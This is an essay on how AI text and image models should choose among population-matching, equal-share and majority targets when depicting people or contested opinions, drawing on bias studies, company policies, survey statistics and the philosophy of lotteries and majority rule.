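An error of zero means a perfect match with the target. When the target is equal shares of light, medium and dark skin, a set of pictures that splits 60/30/10 has an error of 0.127, and the worst possible error is 0.67.

Nizam and Davis tested 36 prompts, 30 for occupations and six for descriptions such as "a smiling person". For each prompt, they generated 50 pictures without the system and 50 for each target. Without the system, their main image model gave 69% of people in high-status jobs the same light skin type and less than 2% either of the two darkest types. With equal shares as the target, those figures changed to 27% and 30%. The average error across occupations fell from 0.129 to 0.030. Three other image models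 improved by similar proportions.

More than 80% of the original pictures for "a smiling person" showed people with light skin, while those for "a person suspected of a crime" skewed toward darker skin. The equal-share fallback brought both sets close to an even spread of skin tones.

Some of the paper's error figures are inconsistent, so their exact values need caution. The published shares for high-status jobs imply an error of about 0.23 before the intervention, but the paper reports 0.18. For DALL·E 2, the percentage improvements by job status don't match the errors printed beside them. The shares themselves changed enough that these discrepancies don't affect the main finding.

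Two earlier methods, EntiGen and ITI-GEN, produced a less even mix of skin tones than no method, because most of their pictures showed people with dark skin. Nizam and Davis think this happens because captions rarely mention light skin in high-status jobs, so asking for light skin has little effect, while asking for dark skin has a strong effect. Seshadri and colleagues found a similar pattern in captions that mention a person's sex. Dividing the pictures between separate prompts reduces the problem.

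The main gap is that the experiments don't show whether the system can match a population. Labour statistics count people by race, while the software measures skin tone, and neither can be worked out reliably from the other. For targets based on race, Nizam and Davis therefore report only whether skin tones moved in the expected direction. They list several other limits:

- The language model may find wrong or biased statistics, and these errors carry over into the pictures.
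- The skin-tone software is coarse and sensitive to lighting.
- They didn't test whether naming a group also changes clothing, expression or background.
- The image model keeps its underlying biases.
- A user could declare a target that excludes a group entirely.

### How AI companies treat contested questions

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. Under the 2025 version, according to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the model should "assume an objective point of view" and "present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* explains that the model must not steer users by leaving out important perspectives. If someone asks about climate policy, it should give both the economic and the environmental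 arguments. This is close to Overton pluralism, but less demanding, because it requires the model to include important views rather than every reasonable one.

Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic wants its Claude models to treat competing political views "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis", which the company calls political even-handedness. Its test uses pairs of prompts from opposing sides. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, one prompt asks the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, a US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and the other asks it to argue that the law weakens it. A grading model compares the two responses. *Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness* reports November 2025 scores of 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 94% for Claude Opus 4.1, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

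This test mostly measures steerable pluralism, because each prompt names the side to argue for. It also resembles equal shares, since both sides should get the same effort however many people support each. A model could score 100% on a question about the road charge by writing equally good essays for and against it, without mentioning the people who want the charge only at rush hour.

The scores also depend on what the grader counts as even-handed. In a check described in Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 graded 250 of the prompts and disagreed with the original grader most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), Anthropic acknowledges that people don't agree on how to define or measure political bias.

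By April 2026 Anthropic was also describing something closer to Overton pluralism, promising "comprehensive, accurate, and balanced responses" on political topics in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). None of these policies is meant to make answers match how common each view is among the public.

A centrist answer may seem neutral and still leave out most of the views people hold. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with an earlier study of how politically slanted people found the same models. OpenAI's o4-mini covered the most views on the 15 questions the studies shared, but people in the earlier study had rated it the second most slanted model. Across seven models, those with better coverage tended to be rated more slanted (a correlation of 0.41), though with so few models this could easily be chance.

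### When there is room for only one answer

A portrait shows one person, and a program that needs a one-word answer can't use three paragraphs. Sorensen and colleagues concede that Overton pluralism requires long responses and suggest other kinds of pluralism for short ones.

Showing several pictures at once can determine who appears but not how often, so the designer still has to choose between matching the population, equal shares and something in between. Covering both sexes requires only one man and one woman. In a set of two, that means 50% women, but a set of ten could have anywhere from one woman to nine. Small sets also can't cover every combination of traits, since two sexes and six skin types make 12 combinations, which won't fit into four pictures.

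Declared targets have the same problem. Nizam and Davis's rounding rule, applied to four pictures of doctors with the percentages in their example, would give two White doctors, one Asian doctor, one from the "other" group and no Black doctors. For a single picture, the White share rounds up to one and the rest round down to zero, so a user who asked for the population's proportions would get the most common answer every time. Picking the group at random according to the declared shares would solve this, but that is sampling from a distribution, so for single pictures a declared target becomes one of the fixed targets.

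The model could instead ask what the user wants. That makes sense when a wrong guess would matter a lot, as with a careers leaflet. Asking about every picture would be tiresome, because almost every prompt leaves dozens of details open.

### Most users will take the default

A setting helps only the people who change it. If 5% of a million users changed it, the other 950,000 would still get the developer's default. Nizam and Davis's system has a default too, which is world statistics where they exist and equal shares otherwise.

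Defenders of user choice can reply that the choice may matter a lot even though few people make it. A company that builds a product on a model can set a target for all its customers, and people with unusual needs gain the most from a choice. A setting would also give some influence to users, most of whom have little say in how these systems are designed, as Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*.

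The better reply is that the default can vary with the request. A model could report the range of views when someone asks about a contested policy, use labour statistics to illustrate a workforce report, and pick a typical tree for a park sign. On this view, developers still have to choose defaults, but no single default suits every request.

### Who decides what is reasonable

Somebody also has to set the minimum support an answer needs to enter the window. As with matching, a high minimum excludes small groups, but here a low one may also make the response too long to read. Participants in OvertonBench fell into an average of 9.6 groups on the political questions. OpenAI has asked some members of the public for help, running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules, but it said the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

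Matching and equal shares also need a filter for unreasonable answers, so this objection doesn't favour either of them. But a mistake in the filter affects more responses when every response contains every view. In the earlier example, an unreasonable answer with 10% support got past the filter about 1,000 times in a million responses under matching and 3,300 times under equal shares. The same filter would let it through 10,000 times under Overton pluralism. Each appearance should do less harm under Overton pluralism, because the reader also sees the alternatives and how few people agree with the answer.

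Choosing which statistics to use also involves a moral judgement. Nizam and Davis decided not to use arrest records for "a person suspected of a crime", because those figures partly reflect how the police behave. That seems right, but the system does use labour statistics, which partly reflect how employers behave. A declared target lets a user see this choice, disagree with it and enter different numbers.

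## Which population and which categories count

A target distribution gives each group a percentage. Before setting the percentages, a designer has to decide which people to count and how to divide them into groups. Matching the population depends mainly on whom the designer counts, while equal shares depend on how the designer groups people. The most common answer can change with either choice.

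### The base rate for "a CEO"

The 10% in the earlier examples is the rounded share of women among Fortune 500 chief executives. Other counts give very different figures.

| People counted | Year | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives of the world's 500 largest companies | 2026 | 6.8% |
| Chief executives of the Fortune 500 | 2026 | 11% |
| Full-time salaried chief executives in the US | 2000 | 18.6% |
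| Senior executives (the "C-suite") | 2026 | about 30% |
| All chief executives in the US | 2025 | 33% |

The world figure comes from Fortune (2026), which counted 34 companies run by women on its Global 500 list. About 139 of the 500 companies are American, since PayPal is last on the list and 139th on the Fortune 500, which ranks only American companies. If women run 11% of those 139, about 15 of the 34 are American, and women run only about 5% of the large companies in the rest of the world.

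The 33% comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which counts about 1.8 million American chief executives, about 3,600 times as many as in the Fortune 500. Even a small change in the prompt, such as "a senior executive" instead of "a CEO", changes which group counts. *If you take your foot off the pedal at all* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that women hold about 30% of senior executive jobs.

A matching model could therefore draw from 7 to 33 women in 100 pictures, and its developer could truthfully call any of those results the real proportion. For this prompt, equal shares give 50 women and the most common answer gives none, whichever reference population the designer picks.

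The date matters too. FRED's *Employed full time*, a table in the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, lists 198,000 women among full-time salaried chief executives in 2000, out of a total of 1,063,000 in a companion table. Lake puts women at 7.4% in the Fortune 500 in 2020, so a developer who fixed the target that year would now be generating a third too few women.

Sometimes the prompt includes a date, which determines the population to match. The American Institute for Boys and Men reports that a broad group of American management jobs went from 87% male in 1968 to 55% male in 2024. A model that matches the population should draw about 13 women in 100 pictures of "a manager in a 1968 office" and about 45 in 100 pictures of a manager today.

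With opinions, the designer may have to choose between matching a model's users and matching the public. Suppose 40% of a city's residents are motorists, who split 30% yes, 60% no and 10% "only at rush hour" on the road charge, and everyone else splits 80/10/10. Together they produce the familiar 60/30/10. Now a company builds a navigation app on the model, and 80% of the app's users are motorists. Matching those users gives 40/50/10, so the most common answer changes from yes to no. Equal shares stay at a third each.

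Google said Gemini should reflect its global user base, which makes sense for pictures because users are the people who see them. For a question about public policy, residents seem the better choice, because the policy also affects people who never use the app.

### The reference class problem

Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 50-year-old smoker who runs marathons will die within ten years. She belongs to the classes of 50-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners, and each has a different death rate.

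The problem is most obvious for frequentists, who define probability as how often something happens within a class. The philosopher Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that versions of rival theories face it as well, including some that treat probability as a degree of belief. He answers that a probability always comes with a condition. A person has one chance of dying given that she smokes and another given that she runs, but no chance of dying apart from any such condition. Hájek accepts that this leaves the practical problem of deciding which condition to rely on.

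On this view, 11% is correct for Fortune 500 chief executives and 33% is correct for all American chief executives. A model has to choose between the two figures only when a prompt names neither group.

Context can narrow the choice of population. "A CEO on the cover of an American business magazine" suggests large American companies, and earlier messages in a conversation may indicate a country or an industry. But each added detail leaves fewer people to count. In an industry with 20 large companies, one appointment can change the share of women by 5 percentage points. A prompt can even describe a single person. "The chief executive of Dow in August 2026" is Karen Carter, so that prompt has a correct answer and needs no base rate. Between these extremes, more detail makes the base rate more relevant but less reliable, and there is no general rule for how much detail the designer should use.

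A designer might try to avoid choosing by averaging over the possible contexts. Wu and Bodhwani write a population's share as a weighted average over groups that don't overlap and together include everyone:

```
overall share  =  w_1 × (share in group 1) + ... + w_n × (share in group n)
```

The weights w are the groups' shares of the population, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing the reference population. To apply the formula to "a CEO", the designer has to decide how much weight to give large companies, small companies and other countries. The Fortune 500 has almost no effect if every CEO counts equally, but it might dominate if the weights reflect which CEOs users probably have in mind.

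### Splitting and merging answers

Equal shares avoid the problem of whom to count, but they depend on the list of options, as splitting "yes" in the road-charge survey showed. Changing the list can change the result even when public opinion stays the same. On a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", two of the five answers express agreement, so equal shares give 40% agreement. If the same question offers only "agree" and "disagree", they give 50%. With a scale of excellent, very good, good, fair and poor, 60% of the answers would be favourable.

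Merging categories can reverse the most common answer. Suppose 35% of people oppose a policy, 33% are strongly in favour and 32% are somewhat in favour. The most common answer is opposition, but if the designer merges the two kinds of support, the most common answer becomes support, at 65%.

The power formula from the start shows how each target responds to this merger.

| Target | Opposition's share with three answers | Opposition's share after merging |
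|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (*a* = 0) | 33% | 50% |
| Matching (*a* = 1) | 35% | 35% |
| *a* = 2 | 37% | 22% |
| Most common answer (very large *a*) | 100% | 0% |

Only matching gives the same result both times. For merging two answers with shares p_1 and p_2 to make no difference, the formula requires

```
(p_1 + p_2)^a  =  p_1^a + p_2^a
```

When both shares are above zero, this holds only if *a* is 1. Below 1, a group gains by splitting into smaller groups, and above 1 it loses. Matching therefore has a substantial advantage, because a designer can't change its results by redrawing the categories after the count.

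However, the advantage is limited because the proof assumes that everyone keeps the same opinion when the categories change. In a real survey, people choose from the answers on offer, so a question with a "somewhat in favour" option may get a different level of support from one without it.

For ordered answers, a designer could also use the median, which is the answer of the middle person when everyone lines up from most opposed to most in favour. In this example the median person is somewhat in favour, and is still in favour if the two kinds of support are merged. The median doesn't help with sex or ethnicity, which have no such order.

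### Skin tones and race groups

Categories cause the same problem in pictures. Nizam and Davis use the six skin types of the Fitzpatrick scale, from dermatology, and equal shares give each type about 17% of the pictures. They report the results in three bins of two types each, which doesn't change the shares because each bin gets 33%. But if there were only two bins, one for the two lightest types and one for everyone else, equal shares would raise light skin from 33% to 50%.

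They also measure their results on the Monk scale, which has ten tones, so equal shares would give each tone 10%. Because the two scales divide skin tones differently, a set of pictures that is perfectly even on one can be uneven on the other.

For occupations, their equal-share target gives the same weight to every group the language model lists for the prompt. If it lists White, Black and Asian doctors, a third of the pictures should show White doctors. If it adds "other", as in one of their examples, the target for White doctors drops to a quarter. The language model's choice of groups therefore changes the target, even though the user asked for equal shares both times.

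Official categories don't settle which groups to count. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts American chief executives at 85.3% White, 5.6% Black, 7.0% Asian and 8.4% Hispanic. These add up to 106.3% because Hispanic people can be of any race, so the four can't serve as separate groups. The three race groups add up to 97.9%. With equal shares, adding an "other" group for the remaining 2.1% would give that group a quarter of the pictures, and "other" doesn't specify what an image model should draw.

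A defender of equal shares can reply that the purpose should determine which groups are on the list. If the aim is to counter discrimination, the list should consist of the groups that face it. This rule is sensible, but it requires the designer to judge which groups face discrimination before calculating equal shares.

### One attribute at a time

In the earlier example of the road charge and bus lanes, a model could match the answers to each question separately and still describe residents who don't exist. The same can happen with the attributes of people in pictures. Women led 55 Fortune 500 companies in June 2026, and Harris (2026), in *Meet the 11 Black Fortune 500 CEOs*, counted 11 Black chief executives that month. A model that matched both totals but picked sex and race independently would draw an average of 1.2 Black women per 500 pictures of chief executives. The actual number of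 Black women could be anywhere from 0 to 11 given those totals.

The true number of Black women was two in June. *From Dow to JPMorgan, these are the most important female exec moves* (Hinchliffe, 2026) reports that it rose to three in July, when Carter took over at Dow. In 10,000 pictures, drawing race and gender independently would give about 24 Black women, while matching the July count would give 60.

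Matching combinations of attributes exactly also has a drawback, because a small population will lack some combinations. Lake reports that Priscilla Almodovar's departure from Fannie Mae in late 2025 left the Fortune 500 without a Latina chief executive. A model that matched the list at that moment would never draw a Latina chief executive. Using all American chief executives as the reference population would avoid this.

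Equal shares and the most common answer have the same weakness. A model that drew only Black women and White men, in equal numbers, would show equal shares of both sexes and both races, but no Black men or White women. For the most common answer, suppose 35% of residents want a road charge but no bus lanes, 35% want bus lanes but no road charge, and 30% want neither. On each question, 65% say no. A model that gives the most common answer to each question will answer no to both, which is the least popular of the three positions.

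Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested whether models reproduce the links between opinions. They used 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. They compared telling a small model, Phi-3 Mini, which group to imitate with using OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the model trained on posts from Reddit forums for each group.

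Williams and colleagues first compared the answers to each question separately. OpinionGPT's answers were closer to the survey than the unmodified model's for all ten groups, and it improved more than the instructed model did for eight of them.

For each pair of questions, they then calculated whether the groups that scored higher on one also tended to score higher on the other. They did this for the survey and for each method, and measured how well each method's pattern agreed with the survey's, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

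| | Agreement between questions | Agreement between topics |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Instructed model | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| One random half of the survey against the other | 0.999 | 0.997 |

OpinionGPT did better than the other method on single questions but worse on the links between questions, and both methods were far below what the human data would allow. A developer who checked only single questions would have chosen OpinionGPT and missed this failure.

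The study used one small model, so larger ones may do better. It compared group averages because the models answered each question independently. The results show that the models misrepresent which opinions go together across groups, but not whether any one simulated person holds a plausible set of views.

Matching every combination of answers is impractical. Twenty yes-or-no questions have more than a million possible sets of answers, and few surveys have more than several thousand respondents. A simpler method is to pick a real respondent at random and give that person's answers throughout. This preserves the links between answers, but only for questions in the survey. For other questions, the model has to infer what that person would say.

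### Missing data and survey error

Even a full count can be uncertain. Lake counted 55 women in the Fortune 500, while another article that Fortune (2026) published the same day gave 56. Data USA's *Chief executives & legislators* puts women at 29.6% of those jobs in 2024, compared with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 33.0% for chief executives in 2025. Including legislators accounts for at most about 0.3 points of that gap, because the bureau counts only about 18,000 of them. The rest must come from the different years and methods.

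A government shutdown stopped the bureau from collecting data in October 2025, so the table's 2025 figures average only 11 months of data. The table also gives no percentages for occupations with fewer than about 50,000 workers, such as funeral home managers and nuclear engineers.

Occupations just above that size can produce strange targets. The table lists 70,000 property appraisers and assessors, of whom 0.0% are Asian, so a model that matched it would never draw an Asian appraiser. The survey's sample probably happened to include none.

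Dividing people into smaller groups makes such errors worse. If a poll of 1,000 people covers two sexes, four age groups and five religions, there are 40 combinations with an average of 25 people in each. The margin of error for a group of 25 is about 20 percentage points. Wu and Bodhwani suggest combining estimates for small groups with those for larger ones, as long as researchers state their assumptions. They also warn against models that produce false differences between groups with similar answers.

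Surveying more people doesn't correct for badly chosen questions. Williams and colleagues note that the World Values Survey grew out of a European project and contains Western assumptions about which values matter. A model could match the survey's results in every country and still miss issues that people in some of those countries would have raised.

### Attributes that a face doesn't show

Some statistics describe attributes that a portrait can't show. *With the exits of Apple's Tim Cook and Dow's Jim Fitterling* (Wahba, 2026) reports that the two departures leave the Fortune 500 with one gay chief executive. That is a base rate of 0.2%, which is probably an undercount because it can include only people who are open about their sexuality. An image model can't match even an accurate rate, because it would have to use stereotypes to make an imaginary executive look gay. A language model that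 writes the executive's biography does face the choice, because it may mention a husband or a wife.

Race is harder, because a picture gives some evidence about it. Nizam and Davis avoid labelling the race of the people in their pictures, arguing that race depends on social context and can't be read reliably from appearance. The people in generated pictures are imaginary, so they can't be asked either. An audit that compares the race of generated faces with labour statistics therefore compares guesses from appearance with what real people reported about themselves. Sex raises a milder version of the problem, because auditing software also judges it from appearance.

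This limits matching most, because matching requires the same attribute in both the statistics and the pictures. An auditor can check for equal shares of skin tones from the pictures alone.

### Who should choose

Developers already make this choice, but much of the research meant to guide them is incomplete. Smith and colleagues distinguish target fairness, which sets an ideal and measures the distance from it, from threshold fairness, which also states how large a distance is acceptable. They find that target fairness is one of the more common approaches and that few studies set a threshold. But a threshold is useful only if the developer has also named a population. For example, if women appear in 12% of a model's images of chief executives, the model is within a tolerance of 5 percentage points when compared with the Fortune 500, but far outside it when compared with all American chief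 executives.

Users are often better placed to choose, because they know what the output is for. Someone illustrating a report on the American workforce needs a different mix of people from someone illustrating an article about the Fortune 500. A declared target can serve both, but only if these users change the default. Smith and colleagues object that relying on prompts to correct a model shifts the burden of fairness to the user. People who appear too rarely in the pictures also have an interest in the choice, and they may not be writing the prompts.

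A legislature could set the target by law. This would give the choice democratic authority, but a fixed percentage would soon be out of date and suit only one country. A law requiring disclosure seems more workable. Wu and Bodhwani already ask researchers to state whose judgements they used and how they sampled them. A developer could similarly publish the population, year and categories behind each default, such as "US chief executives, 2025, by sex". Outsiders could check that description, unlike a promise to "reflect the real world".

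Public deliberation is another option. Wu and Bodhwani cite work on collective constitutions, in which the public helps write the rules a model follows. They caution that rules based on broad agreement may not preserve the full range of disagreement. Organisers also have to decide whom to invite, and selecting a representative panel requires categories such as age, sex and ethnicity. They therefore still have to choose a population and categories before deliberation begins, though the panel could revise that choice after hearing from people who were left out.

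Who should choose also depends on whether the model is meant to describe a population or to act on a default. For a simulated survey, the researcher should name the population, because the research question determines it. A developer setting a default that millions of people receive without asking has a much weaker claim to decide alone, so the case for public input is stronger.

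## What is fair between people who disagree: majority, lottery or equal chances

When a question has no correct answer, a model that gives one view at a time is sharing out something scarce, because each answer could have voiced a different view. Philosophers and economists have long studied how to share influence between people who disagree, and each of the three targets corresponds to a rule they know well:

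- *The most common answer* is majority rule, or plurality rule when no view has more than half the support.
- *Matching* is a lottery weighted by numbers: pick one person at random and do what that person wants. Economists call it random dictatorship. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, calls it lottery voting, a name he takes from Amar (1984), who proposed it for electing representatives.
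- *Equal shares* are an equal-chance lottery between the views, which is a coin toss when there are two.

Suppose a city faces 100 questions like the road charge, and the same three blocs split 60/30/10 every time. The table shows how many questions each bloc wins.

| Rule | 60% bloc | 30% bloc | 10% bloc | Residents who get their way on a typical question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
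| Weighted lottery | about 60 | about 30 | about 10 | 46% |
| Equal chances | about 33 | about 33 | about 33 | 33% |

The lottery figures are averages. The smallest bloc would usually win between 4 and 16 questions and has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of winning none.

The rules in the two lower rows treat people equally in different senses. With equal chances, every resident has the same chance of getting their way, about one in three. The weighted lottery gives residents equal influence, since each is equally likely to be the person picked. Under equal chances, the smallest bloc, with 10% of residents, decides as often as the largest, with 60%, so each of its members has six times the influence of a member of the largest bloc.

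The case against majority rule depends on the same people losing each time. If the blocs were reshuffled at random for every question, everyone would do best under majority rule, because each resident could expect to get their way 60 times, compared with 46 under the lottery and 33 under equal chances.

### Taurek's coin toss

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagines six people who will die without a drug. One of them needs the whole supply, and the other five need a fifth each. Most people would save the five. Taurek would flip a coin, which gives each of the six a 50% chance of living, and he would still flip it if there were fifty people instead of five.

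Taurek's reason is that losses don't add up across people. If the five die, each loses one life, and nobody suffers a loss five times as great. When someone calls five deaths worse than one, he asks whom they are worse for. He can't see why the one person should agree that their death would be the better outcome.

He is less strict than this suggests, because he also thinks the drug's owner may give it to a friend. Lang and Lawlor (2016), in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism*, argue that his position is weaker than a principle that everyone must get an equal chance.

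The main objection, which Saunders takes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, is that a coin toss ignores the extra people on the larger side. A toss is fair with one person on each side, but if four more join one side, the odds stay the same, and those four could reasonably complain that their presence made no difference. Likewise, under equal shares, "only at rush hour" would still get a third of the model's answers if its support doubled from 10% to 20%. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* accepts a coin toss only when the groups are close enough in size, such as 1,000,000 people and 1,000,001.

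Taurek allows one argument for saving the larger group. Suppose everyone on a volcanic island helps pay for a rescue ship, and nobody knows where they will be when the volcano erupts. They could all agree in advance to save the larger group, because that policy gives each of them the best chance of survival. But if most people live in the north and a few live in the south, the southerners know that the ship will go north. Taurek thinks they could not see that policy as showing equal concern for everyone. A model built to serve a whole public is like the ship, and a lasting minority is like the southerners.

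### Broome's account of lotteries

In *Fairness*, Broome (1991) tries to explain why lotteries are fair. His theory is about claims, which are duties owed to a particular person, such as a patient's claim to treatment. It holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so equal claims call for equal treatment. If two patients have equal claims to a single dose, giving it to either one is partly unfair, but a lottery at least treats them equally by giving them the same chance. Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly* that giving the dose to nobody would be perfectly fair on this theory. It would also waste the dose, and Broome allows other moral reasons to outweigh fairness.

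The weights in Broome's lottery are the strengths of people's claims, not the numbers of people on each side. When all claims are equal, each side gets the same chance, whatever its size. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, therefore holds that a coin toss is the only fair way to choose between saving one person and saving five. He adds that we should save the five anyway, because the greater good overrides fairness. If every resident has an equal claim to be heard on the road charge, his reasoning makes equal chances the fair rule, though it could still favour the majority's answer overall. It doesn't directly support matching a 60/30/10 split.

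Kirkpatrick and Eastwood (2015), in *Broome's Theory of Fairness and the Problem of Quantifying the Strengths*, object that the weights are almost impossible to calculate. Sharadin, in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, replies that this objection fails. The weights do seem hard to calculate for the road charge if people who live beside a congested road have a stronger claim than people who rarely visit the centre.

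### Lotteries weighted by numbers

In Taurek's case, a lottery weighted by numbers would give the five an 83% chance of living and the one person a 17% chance. Each extra person improves their group's odds, which answers Scanlon's complaint, and the one person still has some hope. *Can contractualism really avoid aggregation?* argues for this compromise because one person could reasonably reject a coin toss and another could reasonably reject saving the majority. Saunders (2009), in *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, also defends it.

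Adams (2020), in *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries*, objects that a weighted lottery fails to treat each person with equal moral respect. Someone might agree because a lone patient's chance falls from 50% against one other patient to 17% against five, although the patient's need is the same.

Saunders finds the weighting easier to defend in politics than in rescues, because people want their votes to count as well as to get their way. He imagines a society in which three-quarters of people always want the cheaper option and one-quarter will pay for beauty and a clean environment. Over four decisions, the minority would win none under majority rule and an average of two by coin toss. Both results seem unfair to him, and the minority's proportional share would be one decision.

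Proportionality means people get their way less often overall than under majority rule. In another of his examples, five people disagree with three on eight decisions. If the five always win, people get their way 40 times in total. If the three get three of the decisions, the total falls to 34, but everyone gets their way on some decisions.

Saunders also considers arguments for majority rule, including Condorcet's jury theorem, which applies when a question has a right answer and voters are more likely than not to find it. If 101 people each have an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, compared with 60% for one person picked at random. That is a good reason to settle factual questions by majority rule rather than by lottery. The theorem does not apply when residents are weighing the cost to drivers against cleaner air and neither choice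 is objectively better.

Another argument for majority rule rests on May's theorem. Given two options, majority rule is the only rule that always reaches a result, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets one changed vote break a tie. But May considered only rules that don't involve chance, which excludes lotteries.

The most obvious objection to lottery voting is that extremists will sometimes win. Saunders would let courts strike down unjust results or require a minimum level of support, perhaps 10%, which raises the same problems as a filter on a model's answers. Critics may also worry that a group with a chance of winning everything has less reason to compromise. Saunders agrees this would be serious if lotteries rewarded unreasonable demands, but he hopes making votes public would restrain people.

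He recommends lottery voting only where a lasting minority would otherwise have no influence, and expects majority rule to work better where coalitions shift. Amar likewise grants that majority rule has a special appeal where "true pluralism prevails".

### How a model differs from a rescue or an election

A rescue happens once, but a model may answer the same question a million times. Unlike an election result, the opinions it gives don't bind anyone.

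When a model answers the same question many times, giving each answer a fair chance also gives it close to a fair share of the responses. If a matching model answers the road-charge question a million times, "only at rush hour" will almost always appear between 99,000 and 101,000 times, so bad luck can't exclude its supporters. Fixing how many times each answer appears in a batch would remove the remaining luck, and would amount to taking turns. Saunders rejects taking turns in politics, because groups change and each would try to get its turn when an important decision came up. Taking turns is practical for a model because it receives the same question again and again.

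This also weakens Lazenby's (2014) objection to Broome, that the fairness of a lottery should count only after we have made the outcome itself as fair as possible. The objection matters when there is one dose of a drug to give, but with a million answers the designer can deliver the proportions directly, and random sampling is just a convenient way to do it.

The thing being shared is different too. The winner of Taurek's coin toss gets the drug, but when a model answers yes to the road charge, the answer goes to whoever asked, who may oppose the charge. Supporters gain by having their view reach someone else. Missing one such chance is a small loss, so Taurek's argument, which relies on each person facing the loss of their life, has much less force here.

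Philosophers also reserve lotteries for goods that people can't divide, and a model with room for a few paragraphs can divide its answer among several views. Broome and Saunders both treat a lottery as second best. Their reasoning supports giving all three views on the road charge when there is space, and choosing one only when there isn't.

The analogy is closest when an AI system makes a decision that affects several people, such as which patient gets a kidney. Much of the formal work is about such decisions.

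### Averaging gives a minority less than its share

Averaging everyone's preferences seems like a fair compromise. The Moral Machine project asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Noothigattu and colleagues proposed turning each person's answers into weights on features of the outcome, which might include the number of people saved and their ages. The car would score its options using the average weights and choose the one with the highest score.

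Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, test this idea on a simplified population with two groups, each of which agrees internally. They represent each group's weights as an arrow, and the angle between the arrows measures how much the groups disagree. They then look only at choices where the groups disagree and calculate how often the average sides with the minority. If the minority's share of the population is α and the angle between the groups is φ, the average arrow points away from the majority's by an angle δ:

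```
tan δ  =  α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)

minority's share of disputed choices  =  δ / φ
```

| Angle between the groups | Choices they dispute | Disputes won by a 30% minority | Disputes won by a 10% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% | 9.7% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% | 7.0% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% | 2.3% |

When a model averages the preferences of two groups, the minority always wins less than its share, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. Where their preferences are opposed, they partly cancel, and what remains mostly favors the majority.

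Averaging people's weights also rewards those who misreport their preferences. Suppose a 70% majority cares only about saving the young, and a 30% minority cares only about saving as many people as possible. If the first number is the weight on saving the young and the second is the weight on saving more people, their honest weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). These average to (0.7, 0.3), so the minority has some effect. The majority could instead report (0.90, −0.43), as if it preferred to save fewer people. The average then becomes (0.63, 0), which gives no weight to the number of people saved, as the majority wants. The minority can't improve its position by changing its report.

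Feffer and colleagues prove the general result that the majority wins every disputed choice whenever the two groups reach a stable pair of reports, meaning that neither could gain by changing its own. No stable pair exists when the groups are similar in size and almost directly opposed. Taking the median of each weight instead of the average would remove the incentive to lie in this two-group model, but the majority would still win every dispute, even if everyone were honest.

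Random dictatorship solves both problems. It uses the weights of one person picked at random, so a 30% minority wins 30% of disputes on average, whatever the angle. Lying doesn't help, because a person's report matters only if that person is picked, and an honest report then gets them what they want. Feffer and colleagues note the usual objections that the method leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person picked. Those objections are strong for a crash or a transplant, but much less so for an opinion that the model will give again a moment later.

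### When a lottery keeps people honest

Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that random dictatorship is strategyproof as long as the designer sets each person's chance of being picked without using the reports. If the designer instead tries to protect minorities by giving people with unusual opinions a higher chance, someone who cares mainly about the road charge could raise their own chance by giving unusual answers to other questions.

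Wojtowicz and colleagues, like Feffer and colleagues, assume that people judge options by adding up weighted features. Under that assumption, a separate majority vote on each question is also strategyproof. Strategic reporting is therefore a good argument against averaging, but it doesn't settle the choice between majority rule and a lottery.

They also show that a single model with randomness in its responses can give every person the same expected benefit as the lottery would, either exactly or as closely as the designer likes. Under their assumptions, standard training on people's preferences has the same expected effect as picking a random labeller (one of the people who compare responses for the developer) to answer each question. The labellers are then the reference population, even if the developer didn't intend that. This result applies to a model that answers with the probabilities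 it learned from the labels, not to one trained further to seek the highest-rated response.

### The cost of ignoring how much people care

A lottery reflects how many people prefer each option but not how strongly they prefer it. Suppose nine people prefer option A and one prefers option B. If we score each result relative to a coin toss between the two, each of the nine gains 1 point from A and loses 1 from B. The table gives the group's average total when the tenth person cares as much as each of the others, and when that person cares 12 times as much.

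| Rule | Chance of B | Total if the tenth person cares equally | Total if the tenth person cares 12 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 0% | +8 | −3 |
| Weighted lottery | 10% | +6.4 | −2.4 |
| Equal chances | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Best possible | | +8 | +3 |

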